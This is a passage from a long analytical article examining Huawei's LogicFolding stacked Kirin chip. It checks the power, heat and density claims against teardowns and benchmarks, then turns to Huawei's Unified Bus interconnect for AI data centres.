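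Transistor density per footprint is a poor measure of manufacturing skill. Doubling the density of a flat layer yields twice as many transistors from each wafer, whereas adding a second layer requires processing a second wafer. In Caixin's *Huawei Targets 1.4-Nanometer Chip Performance by 2031 With New Design Architecture* (2026), industry insiders caution that Huawei's figures are not directly comparable with progress from one node to the next. A density figure for a stacked chip should therefore be reported with the number of layers.

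Transistor density also depends on what the transistors are used for. In the Kirin 9030 Pro's largest cache, one 128-kilobyte block covers 0.0392 mm². At six transistors per bit, that is 160 MTr/mm², about 50% more than the 105 MTr/mm² that logic reaches when cells fill 68% of the area. A designer could therefore raise the actual transistor density by replacing logic with cache, without any improvement in manufacturing. Huawei's formula avoids this distortion because it considers only logic cells, but this also means it cannot show how much of a second tier is logic.

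Density also doesn't determine speed or energy use. Zhang Binlei of ZICC, whom Caixin also cites, calls the architecture an engineering breakthrough but says it cannot remove the performance gaps between generations of manufacturing. According to Ahmad and Wagner, the flat Kirin's fastest core draws 4.5 watts, while one of Apple's small, efficient cores does 20% more integer work on one watt. They attribute the difference to both the older process and Huawei's core design. Stacking two layers of the same transistors brings them closer together, but each transistor still needs as much voltage as before to switch at a given speed.

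## Why did Huawei's stacked chip use less power?

The Kirin 2026 packs 54% more transistors into each square millimetre than the flat chip before it, so it would produce 54% more heat per square millimetre if each transistor used as much power as before. He Tingbo recalls that heat was the sharpest objection when she first showed LogicFolding in May. In September she replied with measurements in which the folded chip's AI unit, graphics unit and main processor core did the same work as before on 41 to 66% less power. Shorter wires directly explain only a small part of that saving. Most of it came from a lower supply voltage, which folding made possible by saving time in one block and making room in another.

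### The heat objection

The second half of the objection is about where the heat goes. Heat leaves a phone chip mainly through one face, so heat from the farther tier has to pass through the nearer one. In *A Review of Multiscale Thermal Modeling in Heterogeneous 3D ICs*, Barua, Udoy and Aziz (2026) consider this harder to manage when logic is stacked on logic than when memory is stacked on logic, because both tiers can contain hot spots, and one hot spot directly above another adds to its temperature. Hotter transistors also leak more current, which produces more heat. The review cites an analysis of a commercial processor in which naively folding a fast CPU increased the thermal stress, while dividing it with heat in mind greatly reduced that increase.

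Thin silicon makes hot spots worse because it spreads less heat sideways than thick silicon. Manufacturers have to thin one of the wafers in a stacked chip so that vertical conductors can pass through it. *Opportunities and Challenges for 3D Systems and Their Design* (2025) gives an example in which thinned layers made the hottest point about 50 °C hotter at the same power density. It also argues that temperature differences grow with every added layer even if power density stays constant. By that argument, a folded chip has to produce less heat per square millimetre than a flat one to stay as cool.

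### The September measurements

He compared the Kirin 2026 with the Kirin 9030 Pro, block by block, in two modes. At iso-performance, each folded block did as much work per second as its predecessor. In turbo mode, it ran at full speed.

The AI unit performed 29 trillion operations per second (TOPS) in both chips, but the folded version ran at a 63% lower clock frequency and at 0.55 volts instead of 0.85, and used 66% less power. The graphics unit drew one game's most demanding frame at 61 frames per second with 0.2 volts less and 58% less power. The CPU's performance core matched its predecessor's score on HNX, a benchmark made up of slices of common phone apps, at a 9% lower clock frequency, with 0.2 volts less and 41% less power.

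The signal processor was the exception, because its power density (power divided by footprint) rose by 24%. It used 25% less power, but its footprint shrank by 40%, and power density falls only when power shrinks by a larger percentage than the footprint does. The CPU core barely met this condition. Its power fell to 0.59 of the old value and its footprint to 0.625, so its power density fell by about 6%, to 0.59 ÷ 0.625 = 0.94 of the old value.

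He reports that the signal processor in the next chip, the Kirin 2027, already exists in silicon and uses 47% less power than the flat original, at a lower power density. If its footprint were still 60% of the original's, its power density would be about 12% lower.

These comparisons are between two products that differ in more than folding. The new AI unit has four big cores, where the old one had one big core and two efficiency cores. The new CPU core reaches the same score at a 9% lower clock, so it does about 10% more work per clock cycle, and He does not separate the effect of folding from other changes to the core's design. Huawei also had more to gain than a company starting from an efficient chip. SemiAnalysis found that Huawei's starting point, the Kirin 9030 Pro, trailed the leading phone chips by even more in efficiency than in performance.

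### From 41% better efficiency to 41% less power

Huawei has published the CPU's 41% figure with two different meanings. In May, He wrote that the performance core's power efficiency had improved by 41%. In the English abstract of the July version, He reported that power consumption fell by 41% at the same performance.

Cutting power by 41% is a much larger gain than improving efficiency by 41%. A core that does 1.41 times as much work per watt needs 1 ÷ 1.41 = 71% of the power for the same work, a saving of 29%. If the core instead needs 41% less power, it does 1 ÷ 0.59 = 1.69 times as much work per watt, a 69% improvement in efficiency. The July record keeps the old wording in its other abstract, and TechSoda's report on that version also calls the 41% an efficiency improvement.

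The September paper uses the July meaning. The voltages and clock frequencies that Huawei published with it support that reading.

### Testing the explanation

Most of the power a busy chip uses goes into charging and discharging its wires and gates. He puts this dynamic power at roughly 90% of the total in a phone's typical daily use and attributes the rest to leakage. The standard formula is

P = α · C · V² · f

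where C is the capacitance, V the supply voltage and f the clock frequency. This α is the switching activity, the average share of the capacitance that the circuit charges in each cycle, and has nothing to do with the α in He's rule for τ. The voltage appears squared because a higher voltage puts more charge on each wire and also moves that charge through a larger voltage difference.

The July test gives the CPU's voltages as 1.1 and 0.9 volts, according to TechSoda. Together with the 9% lower clock, they leave

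0.91 × (0.9 / 1.1)² = 0.61

of the former power. That is a reduction of 39%, nearly all of the reported 41%. A saving of only 29% would require the folded core to charge about 16% more capacitance per cycle than the flat one, which is possible but a strange result for a design with shorter wires.

For the AI unit, the same calculation gives 0.37 × (0.55 / 0.85)² = 0.15. With no other changes, the unit would have used 15% of its former power, but it used 34%, so it must charge about 2.2 times as much capacitance per cycle. That fits the wider design, because at a 63% lower clock the unit has to do 2.7 times as much work per cycle to maintain the same throughput.

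Reducing the clock frequency alone does not save energy on a given task, because a circuit at half speed uses half the power for twice as long. At equal performance, both chips do the same work each second, so they can be compared by α · C · f, the capacitance the block charges per second. Dividing the change in power by the change in V² gives the change in this quantity.

| Folded block relative to the flat one, at equal performance | CPU performance core | AI unit |
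|---|---|---|
| Clock frequency | 0.91 | 0.37 |
| Capacitance charged per cycle | 0.97 | 2.2 |
| Capacitance charged per unit of work | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Voltage squared | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Power | 0.59 | 0.34 |

The lower voltage alone would have reduced power by 33% in the CPU core and 58% in the AI unit. Charging less capacitance for the same work cut the remaining power by 12% and 19%, respectively. Because the two effects multiply, their shares are best compared on a logarithmic scale, where voltage accounts for about three quarters of the CPU core's saving and four fifths of the AI unit's. The capacitance figures are approximate, because an error of 10 millivolts in the lower voltage would shift them by two or three percentage points.

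### How much the shorter wires saved

He explains that a chip uses more energy sending signals through its wires than switching its gates, like an office worker who spends more energy commuting than working. Folding the chip saves energy by shortening the wires.

Outside research supports the premise. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) cites a 2004 finding that wires accounted for roughly half of dynamic power, and says their share has probably grown since. *Attojoule Optoelectronics for Low-Energy Information Processing and Communications* (2016) gives a physical reason. The transistors in a small gate have about as much capacitance as the wire to a nearby gate. Nearly every signal travels at least that far, and most go further, so communication uses most of the dynamic energy.

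The energy saved also depends on how much shorter the wires became. In typical cores, Huawei's wires on folded paths became about 20% shorter. If wires account for half the total capacitance, that removes 10% of the total, and if they account for 70%, it removes 14%. Clock wiring switches in almost every cycle, so removing more than half the clock buffers in one block would add to the saving there. The 12% and 19% in the table are about what one would expect from these changes and some other improvements in the design.

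A controlled comparison gives a similar figure. *Fine-Grained 3-D IC Partitioning Study With a Multicore Processor* (Jung, Song and colleagues, 2015) compared flat and two-tier layouts of the same eight-core processor, simulated at equal speed in a 28-nanometre process. Stacking whole blocks saved about 10% of the power. Folding five types of block across the two tiers and joining the tiers face to face raised the saving to 20%, or nearly 22% once the researchers included the power supply wiring. The savings came from shorter wires, fewer buffers and smaller or less leaky gates, which the designers could use because signals crossed the shorter wires with time to spare.

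Around 20% is therefore a reasonable estimate of the reduction from folding without a lower voltage, which would have been too small to overcome the critics' objection about heat. If Huawei's CPU core had charged 12% less capacitance but stayed at 1.1 volts, its power density would have been 0.88 ÷ 0.625 = 1.41 times the old value.

The September paper acknowledges in its body that lower voltage saved more power than shorter wires, although its abstract and conclusion focus mainly on the wires. It also says the CPU core received only the linear saving from shorter wires and not the full quadratic saving from lower voltage. The paper's own figures contradict this, since the core's power fell by a third when its voltage dropped by 200 millivolts.

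### Time for the CPU, room for the AI unit

Lowering the voltage makes transistors slower, so a designer has to find the extra time somewhere. A common approximation for the delay of a gate is

delay ∝ V / (V − V_t)^1.3

where V_t is the threshold voltage. With a threshold of 0.3 volts, going from 1.1 to 0.9 volts makes gates about 19% slower. The CPU core's clock period became only 10% longer. For the core still to work, its critical paths must have become about 8% shorter in some other way. That is a little less than the 11% or so implied by the folded core's higher maximum frequency, so shorter wires can plausibly explain it. In the CPU, Huawei did save time by folding and spend it on a lower voltage.

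For the AI unit, however, the same approximation shows that gates take about 1.8 times as long to switch at 0.55 volts as at 0.85, but each clock cycle lasts 2.7 times as long. The slower clock would have left more than enough time even if the wires had stayed the same length. A flat AI unit with as many parallel circuits could therefore also have run at a much lower voltage.

Folding helped the AI unit mainly by providing room. He says the extra transistors it allowed within the chip's footprint made the four big cores possible. In her scheme, parallel circuits, such as those in the AI unit, the graphics unit and the signal processor, benefit most because a designer can add copies and run them all more slowly. A program that must run its steps in order cannot use copies of the same core in this way. Huawei's software therefore also divides tasks among several small, efficient cores where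 possible, leaving less work for the big one.

The 66% power saving, Huawei's largest figure, depended on more silicon at least as much as on shorter delays, which affects how much of it can be credited to the Tau Scaling Law. Companies with denser transistors can make the same trade on a single layer.

### The AI unit's footprint

The AI unit's reported figures also imply that its footprint grew. With 34% of the old unit's power and 27% of its power density, the new unit must have about 0.34 ÷ 0.27 = 1.26 times the footprint. Given rounding in the two percentages, the ratio could be between about 1.22 and 1.30.

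In her discussion of hot spots, however, He writes that folding shrinks the footprint of the AI unit and other hot blocks, leaving room for heat to spread sideways. The AI unit's chart doesn't show whether its footprint shrank, because it covers performance, frequency, voltage, power and power density, but not area. Only the signal processor's chart includes a footprint.

The two statements are compatible if she means that the new AI unit is smaller than it would have been on a flat chip. If it fills both tiers, it has 2 × 1.26 = 2.5 times as much silicon as before, which is about right for a unit with 2.4 times the maximum output. On a flat chip, it would then cover twice its present footprint. But the unit takes up more of the chip than it did in the Kirin 9030 Pro, the baseline for all the percentages.

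Part of the 73% drop in the AI unit's power density, the most impressive number in He's paper, comes from spreading the heat over a larger area. At the unit's old footprint, the drop would have been 66%. If the unit had shrunk as much as the CPU core, it would have been 46%. That would still be a large improvement, so the inconsistency does not invalidate He's reply about the AI unit.

### Keeping hot spots apart

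Lower power density reduces the amount of heat but does not address the buried tier. He argues that the junction temperature, the temperature inside the transistors, ultimately limits a chip. She says the bottom tier runs a few degrees warmer than the top one, and that Huawei allows for this by placing the hottest blocks where heat escapes most easily.

A rough calculation suggests that a few degrees is plausible. If the buried tier sends one watt of heat per square millimetre through 10 micrometres of wiring and insulation that conducts heat no better than glass, the temperature difference across that layer is about 7 °C. Copper in the layer would reduce it. The bond itself should add little. *Thermal and Acoustic Measurements of Hybrid Bonding Stacks* explains that engineers expect hybrid bonds to have low thermal resistance because a thin layer of copper and insulator replaces the solder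 and the filler around it.

The claim that heat spreads sideways is the weaker part of He's defence. The Economic Observer's *华为更新韬定律论文，首次详细公开逻辑折叠工艺参数* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report on the July version, describes packaging firms grinding away a chip's substrate, leaving only the thin active layer and the copper wiring. Silicon that thin conducts heat sideways poorly. He also argues that dividing the power between two tiers lowers the heat per cubic millimetre. But the tiers are only micrometres apart and their heat leaves through the same area, so watts per square millimetre are still the better guide.

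Controlling heat therefore has to depend much on where the blocks are placed. *3D堆叠不会烧！华为韬定律用实测数据反驳3D堆叠发热论* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site 快科技, reports that the designers avoided folding high-power circuits and kept hot subsystems apart. Yet He says her engineers folded the most active blocks. Both can be true if the engineers folded selected paths in those blocks and left the most power-hungry circuits on one tier. She adds that design tools should alternate hot and cool logic between tiers so that hot spots do not sit on top of one another.

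Simulations by Jung and colleagues give some independent support to the idea that a folded processor can stay within temperature limits. Folding raised the power density in the core area by 72% compared with a stack of unfolded blocks, yet the maximum temperature stayed in a similar range. Half of each hot block had moved to the tier nearer the heat sink, the vertical connections helped carry heat away, and total power was lower. But their chip had a heat sink, and they compared it with another stacked chip, so the result does not show that a folded phone chip runs as cool as a flat one.

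Measured temperatures would settle this better than power densities. ChinaXiv, the Chinese preprint server that hosts the September paper, describes it as containing temperature measurements, but the charts show only power density, and He cites no test to support the stated difference of a few degrees between the tiers. The July comparison took place at an ambient temperature of 25 °C. A phone in a warm pocket or direct sunlight starts hotter, which increases leakage and leaves less margin.

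### Running flat out

The same chip can also run hotter than its predecessor. In turbo mode, the AI unit reaches 70 TOPS at 0.7 volts, 141% more than before. The graphics unit produces 42% more frames, and the CPU core scores 18% higher on HNX. He states that power density in these modes is higher than in the flat chip.

For the AI unit, the earlier figures allow an estimate of how far. If it still charges 0.81 times as much capacitance per operation, its power in turbo mode is

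0.81 × 2.41 × (0.7 / 0.85)² = 1.33

times the old unit's. Spread over the larger footprint, that makes its power density about 6% higher. Each operation still uses 45% less energy than before, so the unit is more efficient even when it runs hotter.

The CPU core has less thermal margin. If it needed the old 1.1 volts to reach 3.1 gigahertz, it would use about 9% more power than its predecessor at 2.75 gigahertz, in 62.5% of the area, so its power density would be around 75% higher. The actual voltage may be lower, but the example shows why a folded core that runs cool at equal performance may be unable to hold its top speed for long. The phone's software would then have to limit how long the core runs at that speed. Independent tests of the finished phone are a better guide to sustained speed than measurements at equal performance.

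### A time law without an energy rule

τ scaling is not an energy law, as He concedes. A folded chip that ran faster but used more power would still satisfy it and, as she puts it, drain the battery by lunchtime. The Kirin used less power because her team chose to use the time it had gained to lower the voltage.

Under Dennard's rules, capacitance and voltage both fell by a factor of κ, so the energy of each switching event, C · V², fell by a factor of κ³. With κ = 1.4, it dropped to 36% of its former value in one generation while the circuit also became faster, so designers did not have to choose between speed and energy. Under τ scaling, they have to divide each gain between the two, and He's formulas do not include a rule for doing so.

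There is also a limit to how far voltage can be lowered. The National Research Council's figures imply a practical minimum supply voltage of about 0.6 volts. Huawei's AI unit is already at about that limit when it matches its predecessor at 0.55 volts. Lowering the voltage again to 0.5 volts would save another 17%, compared with 58% from the first reduction. The CPU core, at 0.9 volts, has more room, but Huawei also wants to raise its clock frequency every year, which leaves less time for the slower switching that a lower voltage causes.

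He Tingbo nevertheless calls time headroom "the instrument" and energy "the prize", and expects people to judge the next decade of the law by how little power folded chips use. Her yearly targets for α don't include a figure for energy, so Kirin chips could meet the phone target of 1.3 every year and still use more power with each generation.

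## What did outsiders find in the chip that shipped?

He Tingbo published her power measurements on 4 September 2026, before anyone outside Huawei could buy the chip. Three days later Huawei launched it as the Kirin 9050 Pro in the Mate XT 2, a tri-fold phone that costs at least 19,999 yuan (about $3,000). Caixin's *Huawei Unveils First Mass-Produced Logic-Folding Chip in New Tri-Fold Phone* (2026) describes the launch as part of Huawei's effort to get around US export controls. According to TechNode, Huawei had not introduced a new Kirin at a flagship launch for six years. The phone went on sale on 12 September, and the chip appeared in the most expensive Mate 90 models on 1 October.

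Sources disagree about which phones contain which version of the chip. In November, Huawei listed the 9050 Pro for the Mate XT 2, the Mate 90 Pro Max series and the Mate 90 RS, according to 凤凰网科技's *华为详解麒麟9050系列* (2026). But 郭局 writes in *登顶之路不只有一条，华为Mate 90全系韬芯片踏光向前* (2026) that some Pro Max phones contain a plain Kirin 9050, and some test reports use that name for the chip in the Mate XT 2. Results from different phones may therefore describe different versions.

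### Launch figures against an older chip

Huawei said the Mate XT 2 performed 42% better overall than the previous model, with 24% more single-core and 52% more multi-core performance. Single-core tests run one task on the fastest core, while multi-core tests load all the cores at once. TrendForce's *Huawei, Xiaomi Unveil New Foldables on Same Day* (2026) identifies the previous model's chip as the Kirin 9020, which is older than the Kirin 9030 Pro that He uses as her baseline. The launch percentages therefore reflect both the ordinary shrink from SMIC's N+2 process to N+3 and the fold.

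Geekerwan, a Chinese team that reviews phones and chips on video, found that the new chip had 20% higher multi-core performance and 14% higher single-core performance than the Kirin 9030 Pro. If Huawei's benchmark would show similar gains, the 9030 Pro had already improved on the 9020 by about 27% in multi-core performance (1.52 ÷ 1.20), more than the folded chip then added, and by about 9% in single-core performance.

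Figures for "overall" performance also include software. The Mate 90 Pro's Kirin 9035 is not a folded chip. 郭局 reports that its CPU is 11% faster than its predecessor's, its graphics unit 10% faster and its AI unit 51% faster, yet Huawei puts the gain for the whole phone at 20%. The corresponding figure for the folded chip in the Mate 90 series is 31%. Nobody can work out how much of that 31% comes from folding without knowing how Huawei weights these parts.

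### What is on each die

Geekerwan had a laboratory cut through a Kirin 9050 Pro, then rebuilt its interior as a 3D model. Bùi reports that the upper of the two dies holds most of the computing circuits. The lower one holds caches, input and output interfaces, and phase-locked loops, which generate clock signals. Geekerwan says the upper die was made with the N+3 process and the lower one with the older N+2. Neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed this, but IT之家 reports that an observer who studied Kurnal Insights' photographs reached the same conclusion.

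The two dies together contain 241 mm² of silicon, 72% more than the flat Kirin 9030 Pro, but the new chip takes up less room in the phone.

Downing asked how much logic Huawei had actually stacked, given what the lower die contained. On this evidence, little of the logic sits directly on top of other logic, so the chip resembles AMD's stacked cache in that respect.

In Huawei's chip, however, every major block extends over both dies. In the fastest CPU core, most of the execution units, which carry out calculations, are on the upper die. The L1 and L2 caches, the two small memories closest to the core, are on the lower die, directly beneath the units that load and store data. Bùi reports the same kind of division in the graphics unit, AI unit, signal processor and modem.

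AMD's extra layer enlarges the slower L3 cache, which a core checks only when L1 and L2 lack the data it needs. A core typically reads its L1 cache in about four cycles, or 1.3 nanoseconds at the new Kirin's top speed of 3.1 gigahertz. Within that time, the Kirin has to send a request down through the bond, find the data and return it to the upper die. The core's fastest and most frequent memory accesses therefore depend on the connection between the dies, unlike in AMD's design.

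Huawei gave a similar description in October. Xu Songyu, who manages its phone-chip products, said the route between a CPU core and its L1 and L2 caches is a typical critical path, according to 雷峰网's *首款韬定律逻辑折叠芯片量产，麒麟9050让华为旗舰手机玩出什么新花样？*. Laying out the circuits along this route on both tiers allowed a higher frequency. Xu's account fits He's statement in May that Huawei had folded only selected critical paths.

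The layout fits Huawei's broader claims less well. According to TechSoda's summary, the July paper promises to escape the usual limits of 3D stacking, in which each layer holds separate functional blocks. The Kirin does split blocks across layers, but mostly by separating computing circuits from memory. Huawei has folded processor cores, but the teardown shows little sign that it has split the logic inside them gate by gate.

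### Consequences for density and heat

He wrote that density rose from 155 to 238 million transistors per square millimetre without a change of process. If Geekerwan is right about the lower die, the process did change, because half the silicon went back a generation. That could still be sensible, because memory and analog circuits usually benefit less than logic from a newer process, and an older one is often cheaper.

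The older process might also explain why Huawei's folded CPU core needs 25% more silicon than the flat one. By Huawei's density figures for the two processes, the same circuits need about 23% more room in N+2. If engineers left 62.5% of the old core's area on the upper die and moved the other 37.5% to the lower one, the moved part would grow to 46% of the old core's area. It would still fit beneath the upper part, with about a quarter of the space left for vertical conductors and other circuits. Real caches would not scale exactly like this, but the sizes are plausible.

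The claim of 238 is more doubtful as a measure of logic density. Huawei's formula counts transistors in logic cells, but the lower die holds mostly other circuits. Packing many cache transistors under a processor is useful, but logic on the upper die should be no denser than in the flat chip if both use N+3.

The layout also makes the heat problem easier than critics expected, because the circuitry beneath the busy execution units is mostly cache, which usually runs cooler. The first Kirin therefore cannot show whether two layers of busy logic would stay cool.

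### Speed against other phone chips

快科技's *韬定律表现如何！麒麟9050完整性能测试* (2026) gives Geekerwan's Geekbench 7 results from the Mate XT 2. Geekbench 7 is a benchmark of common computing tasks. The last two columns show the Kirin 9050 Pro's scores as a percentage of each of the other chips' scores.

| Chip | Single-core score | Multi-core score | Kirin 9050 Pro, single-core | Kirin 9050 Pro, multi-core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
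| Apple A19 Pro | 3,421 | 10,099 | 53% | 81% |
| MediaTek Dimensity 9400 | 2,520 | 8,571 | 72% | 95% |
| Kirin 9050 Pro | 1,813 | 8,159 | – | – |
| Apple A17 Pro | 2,725 | 7,784 | 67% | 105% |
| Qualcomm Snapdragon 8 Gen 3 | 1,987 | 7,126 | 91% | 114% |
| Kirin 9030 Pro | 1,596 | 6,802 | 114% | 120% |

The Kirin is much more competitive when many cores share the work. Part of its multi-core gain probably comes from a different mix of cores. TechWeb's *跳出摩尔定律* (2026) reports that Huawei replaced four middle-sized cores with six, two built for performance and four for efficiency, and cut the number of the smallest cores to two. Folding may have helped make room for the extra cores, but the benchmark cannot separate the effect of those cores from the effect of shorter wires.

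In single-core work, the new chip is slower than Qualcomm's 2023 chip and about half as fast as Apple's A19 Pro. Clock speed explains some of the gap, but core design matters too. Citing SemiAnalysis's work on the Kirin 9030 Pro, Tom's Hardware reports that the 9030 Pro's fastest core did about as much per clock cycle as Arm's Cortex-X2, introduced in 2021. The new chip's 14% gain is only slightly larger than the 12.7% increase in its maximum clock speed, which suggests that Huawei has done little to close the gap in work per cycle.

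Geekerwan's scores may understate the chip's performance. Geekbench 7 had not been adapted to Huawei's HarmonyOS operating system, so the largest and middle-sized cores ran at reduced clock speeds during the test. The thin Mate XT 2 also limits cooling. 快科技 estimates that the chip's performance is 10 to 15% higher than the scores indicate. Even with 15% added, the Kirin would reach only 61% of the A19 Pro's single-core score, but 93% of its multi-core score.

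Other runs scored far lower. *Huawei Mate 90 Pro Max* (Amprazis, 2026) reports a Geekbench 7 entry of about 1,528 points single-core and 6,169 multi-core. Those scores are lower than Geekerwan's for the previous chip, more likely because the test ran through software that lets HarmonyOS phones use Android apps than because folding made the Kirin slower. 快科技 reports that one such program, 卓易通, reduces multi-core performance by 15 to 35%, enough to account for the 24% difference. However, the reported single-core loss is only 5 to 7%, too small to account for the 16% difference there.

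The American investment research firm Bernstein reached a similar result to Geekerwan's using the older Geekbench 6. The new Kirin's multi-core performance was about 20% above that of the Kirin 9030 Pro and slightly ahead of Apple's A17 Pro, according to 快科技's *华为麒麟9050 Pro多核反超A17 Pro，差距缩至3年* (2026). Bernstein puts Huawei about three years behind Apple, down from four for the previous Kirin. That estimate is reasonable for multi-core work, since the A17 Pro dates from 2023, but in single-core work the new Kirin is a third slower than the A17 Pro. iXBT's *Недооценённый прорыв* (2026) adds Bernstein's estimate that the Kirin is about 30% behind Apple's newest chip, the 2-nanometre A20 Pro.

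Some early praise was stronger than these results support. On the day of the launch, the industry analyst Ma Jihua said the chip could perform as well as the leading Apple, Qualcomm and MediaTek chips, according to *Huawei launches high-performance Kirin 9050 Pro chip* (Li and Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. In the same article, Liu Wei of the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications was more careful and acknowledged a remaining gap in single-core performance.

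The only figures available for Xiaomi's XRING O3, announced the same day as the Kirin, are the maker's specifications. TrendForce lists a 3-nanometre process, ten cores and a top clock speed of 4.35 gigahertz, 40% above the Kirin's. A higher clock speed does not by itself make a chip faster, so a comparison would require running the same tests on both phones.

The AI unit came closest to Huawei's stated performance. Geekerwan measured 67.7 trillion operations per second, compared with a theoretical maximum of 70 and with 29 for the previous chip. Huawei also advertises that the phone can run a language model with 30 billion parameters, whose weights alone would normally need about 15 gigabytes of memory at four bits each. 雷峰网 explains that the model is divided into specialized parts, called experts, and uses only some of them at a time. The phone keeps frequently used experts in working memory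 and the rest in flash storage, which reduces the extra memory needed to less than 2.5 gigabytes, so the feature depends at least as much on software as on folding.

These results also give a first indication of how fast τ is falling. He's target for phones requires response times to fall by a factor of 1.3 each year. In Geekbench, one year's gain over the Kirin 9030 Pro was a factor of 1.14 on one core and 1.20 on all cores. Huawei's own figure for the whole Mate 90 Pro Max, 1.31, would meet the target, and the AI unit's measured throughput rose by a factor of 2.3. Whether the first folded chip met the target depends on which of these measures Huawei counts as τ.

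### Power and temperature

Geekerwan found that the CPU used over 30% less power than its predecessor at the same clock frequency, according to 快科技. By He's account, the folded core also needs a 9% lower clock frequency for the same performance. Even if the lower frequency allowed no further reduction in voltage, the core would use at most 0.70 × 0.91 = 0.64 times as much power as the old one, a saving of at least 36%. Huawei's figure of 41% is therefore more likely to mean 41% less power, as He claims, than a 41% improvement in efficiency, which would save only 29%.

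Huawei's November statement nevertheless went back to describing the 41% as an efficiency gain. Huawei's figures for the graphics unit are even less consistent. In September, He reported 58% less power in one game's most demanding frame. Huawei then claimed 45% less power in October, according to 雷峰网, and 45% better efficiency in November, according to 凤凰网科技, which would mean only 31% less power. Different tests could explain the change from 58% to 45%, but the October and November claims appear to describe the same result, and only one of them can be right.

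Geekerwan also tested games on the Mate 90 Pro Max. In *Genshin Impact*, at a resolution of 890 lines, the phone held a steady 60 frames per second while the whole device drew 4.2 watts. TechWeb ranks it as more efficient than some phones with Qualcomm's Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5, and close to the iPhone 17 Pro Max, which uses the A19 Pro. In *Wuthering Waves*, the Huawei phone beat some phones with MediaTek's Dimensity 9500 but could display the game at only 648 lines. Fewer lines mean less work per frame, and TechWeb does not give the rivals' resolutions, so the rankings are weak evidence of equal efficiency.

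The comparison with Huawei's previous Pro Max phone is more convincing. In *Wuthering Waves*, the frame rate rose sharply while power fell. In *Neverness to Everness*, a newer and more demanding game, the phone produced over 10 more frames per second while using about 0.4 watts more power. The chip also beat Google's Tensor G6, made on TSMC's newer N3P process, in multi-core CPU performance and graphics efficiency. A better architecture can therefore partly make up for an older process, at least against a chip that is not the fastest made on the newer process.

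These tests provide power figures but no temperatures. A phone that draws 4.2 watts has to get rid of 4.2 watts of heat, so folding should not make its case unusually hot in *Genshin Impact*. Total power does not determine how hot the hottest transistors get, because a small area can be far hotter than the chip's average. Bernstein judged the new Kirin's heat control better than its predecessor's, but 快科技 reports no temperatures to support this. Asked about heat in October, Xu said that shorter distances reduce the power needed for communication. 雷峰网 noted that tests are still needed to judge local hot spots and sustained speed.

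### The bond and the vertical conductors

The most detailed laboratory work on Huawei's recent phone chips is on the flat Kirin 9030 Pro. SemiAnalysis measured its cells and wires, and TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* reconstructed how SMIC makes it, including the full set of lithography masks. These analyses are a reliable starting point for studying the new chip, but they contain no information about bonding because the Kirin 9030 Pro is flat.

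Geekerwan's teardown allows one check on the vertical construction, and the result does not match Huawei's description. The team counted about 80,000 through-silicon vias and estimated that the transistor-free zones around them take up 8% of the lower die's usable area. The limits He gives are 1.5 micrometres for both the width of a via and the margin around it, so each via would block at most about 20 square micrometres, and 80,000 would block at most about 1.3% of the die. The reported 8% implies about 120 square micrometres per via, or a square 11 micrometres across. Huawei may have left extra space around groups of vias, or the vias may be larger than He states.

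No outside measurement of the bonding pitch is known. The 1.5 micrometres repeated in press reports comes from Huawei, as does the count of over 50 million bonds, including more than five million that carry signals. The pitch and the total bond count are consistent with the photographed size of the dies. A laboratory could test both by measuring the distance between a few neighbouring pads, because only about 13 million pads would fit if the pitch were 3 micrometres. Huawei's figures of 20% shorter wires and 40% faster SRAM would be much harder to check, because the comparison would require a flat version of the same circuits.

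## How is the law applied to AI data centres?

Folding a phone chip shortens wires that are a fraction of a millimetre long. In an AI data centre, data may travel tens of metres between thousands of chips, which He treats as the same problem on a larger scale. She writes that moving data uses over 80% of the energy in a large AI cluster and that storing it accounts for over 70% of the system's cost. Reducing data's travel time should therefore matter at least as much as faster computing.

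Silicon Semiconductor calls both percentages estimates, and He cites no measurements for them. An AI chip also moves data along its own wires and to and from its memory, and a better network would not change that. The 80% figure therefore doesn't show how much energy a better network could save.

The network also matters to Huawei because a larger number of slow chips can make up for fast ones only if they don't spend their time waiting for one another. In the keynote *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, Xu (2025), one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said that the company lacked access to advanced process nodes and so concentrated on connecting more chips. Huawei calls a group of cabinets that works as one computer a SuperPoD. The first, the Atlas 900 A3, has up to 384 Ascend 910C chips, Huawei's AI processors of 2025. Huawei's cloud business offers it as CloudMatrix384.

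Many current language models make heavy demands on such a network because they are divided into parts called experts, which are spread over many chips. For every token (a word or piece of a word), the system sends data to several experts and collects their results, and it repeats this in layer after layer. *UBEP* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Nanjing University and Huawei, cites research that puts this exchange at about 47% of execution time on average.

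### Unified Bus: reading another machine's memory

In a conventional cluster, data passes through several protocols. PCIe connects a processor to the devices in its own machine, NVLink or a similar link connects neighbouring AI chips, and Ethernet or InfiniBand connects the machines. Each change of protocol adds a conversion, a temporary copy and an exchange of control messages. Huawei's Unified Bus (UB) replaces these protocols with a single one.

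The main alternative is remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which a network card reads another machine's memory without involving that machine's processor. Li (2026), in *OpenURMA*, built an independent version of UB from Huawei's public specification and compared it with RDMA. To read 64 bytes by RDMA, a processor writes a request into its own memory and signals the network card. The card fetches the request, sends it, receives the data and writes a completion notice, which the processor then fetches. These steps cross the PCIe link four times, which takes about 1.5 of the read's roughly 2 microseconds. Transmission over the wire takes about 0.2 microseconds.

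UB puts the network controller on the processor's internal bus. The processor issues an ordinary load instruction, as it would for its own memory. The controller detects that the address belongs to another machine, sends a packet and returns the value directly to the processor. This removes the request queue, the signal, the notice and all four PCIe crossings. The processor has to wait for the value, so the method suits short reads. Long transfers still go through a queue.

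Putting the controller there is practical only if it needs little memory. An RDMA card keeps a record for each pairing of a local application with a remote endpoint. With 1,024 of each, it needs about a million records of 512 bytes, or 537 megabytes. UB keeps one set of records for applications and another for remote machines, so the two numbers add instead of multiplying. Li calculates a total of about 110 kilobytes, which fits on the chip.

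Preparing memory for remote access is also quicker with UB than with RDMA. RDMA requires the target machine to register a block of memory and send its address and an access key to the other machines. UB can map the remote memory into a local address range, and *StrataCL* (2026) reports that registration takes a ninth as long on average.

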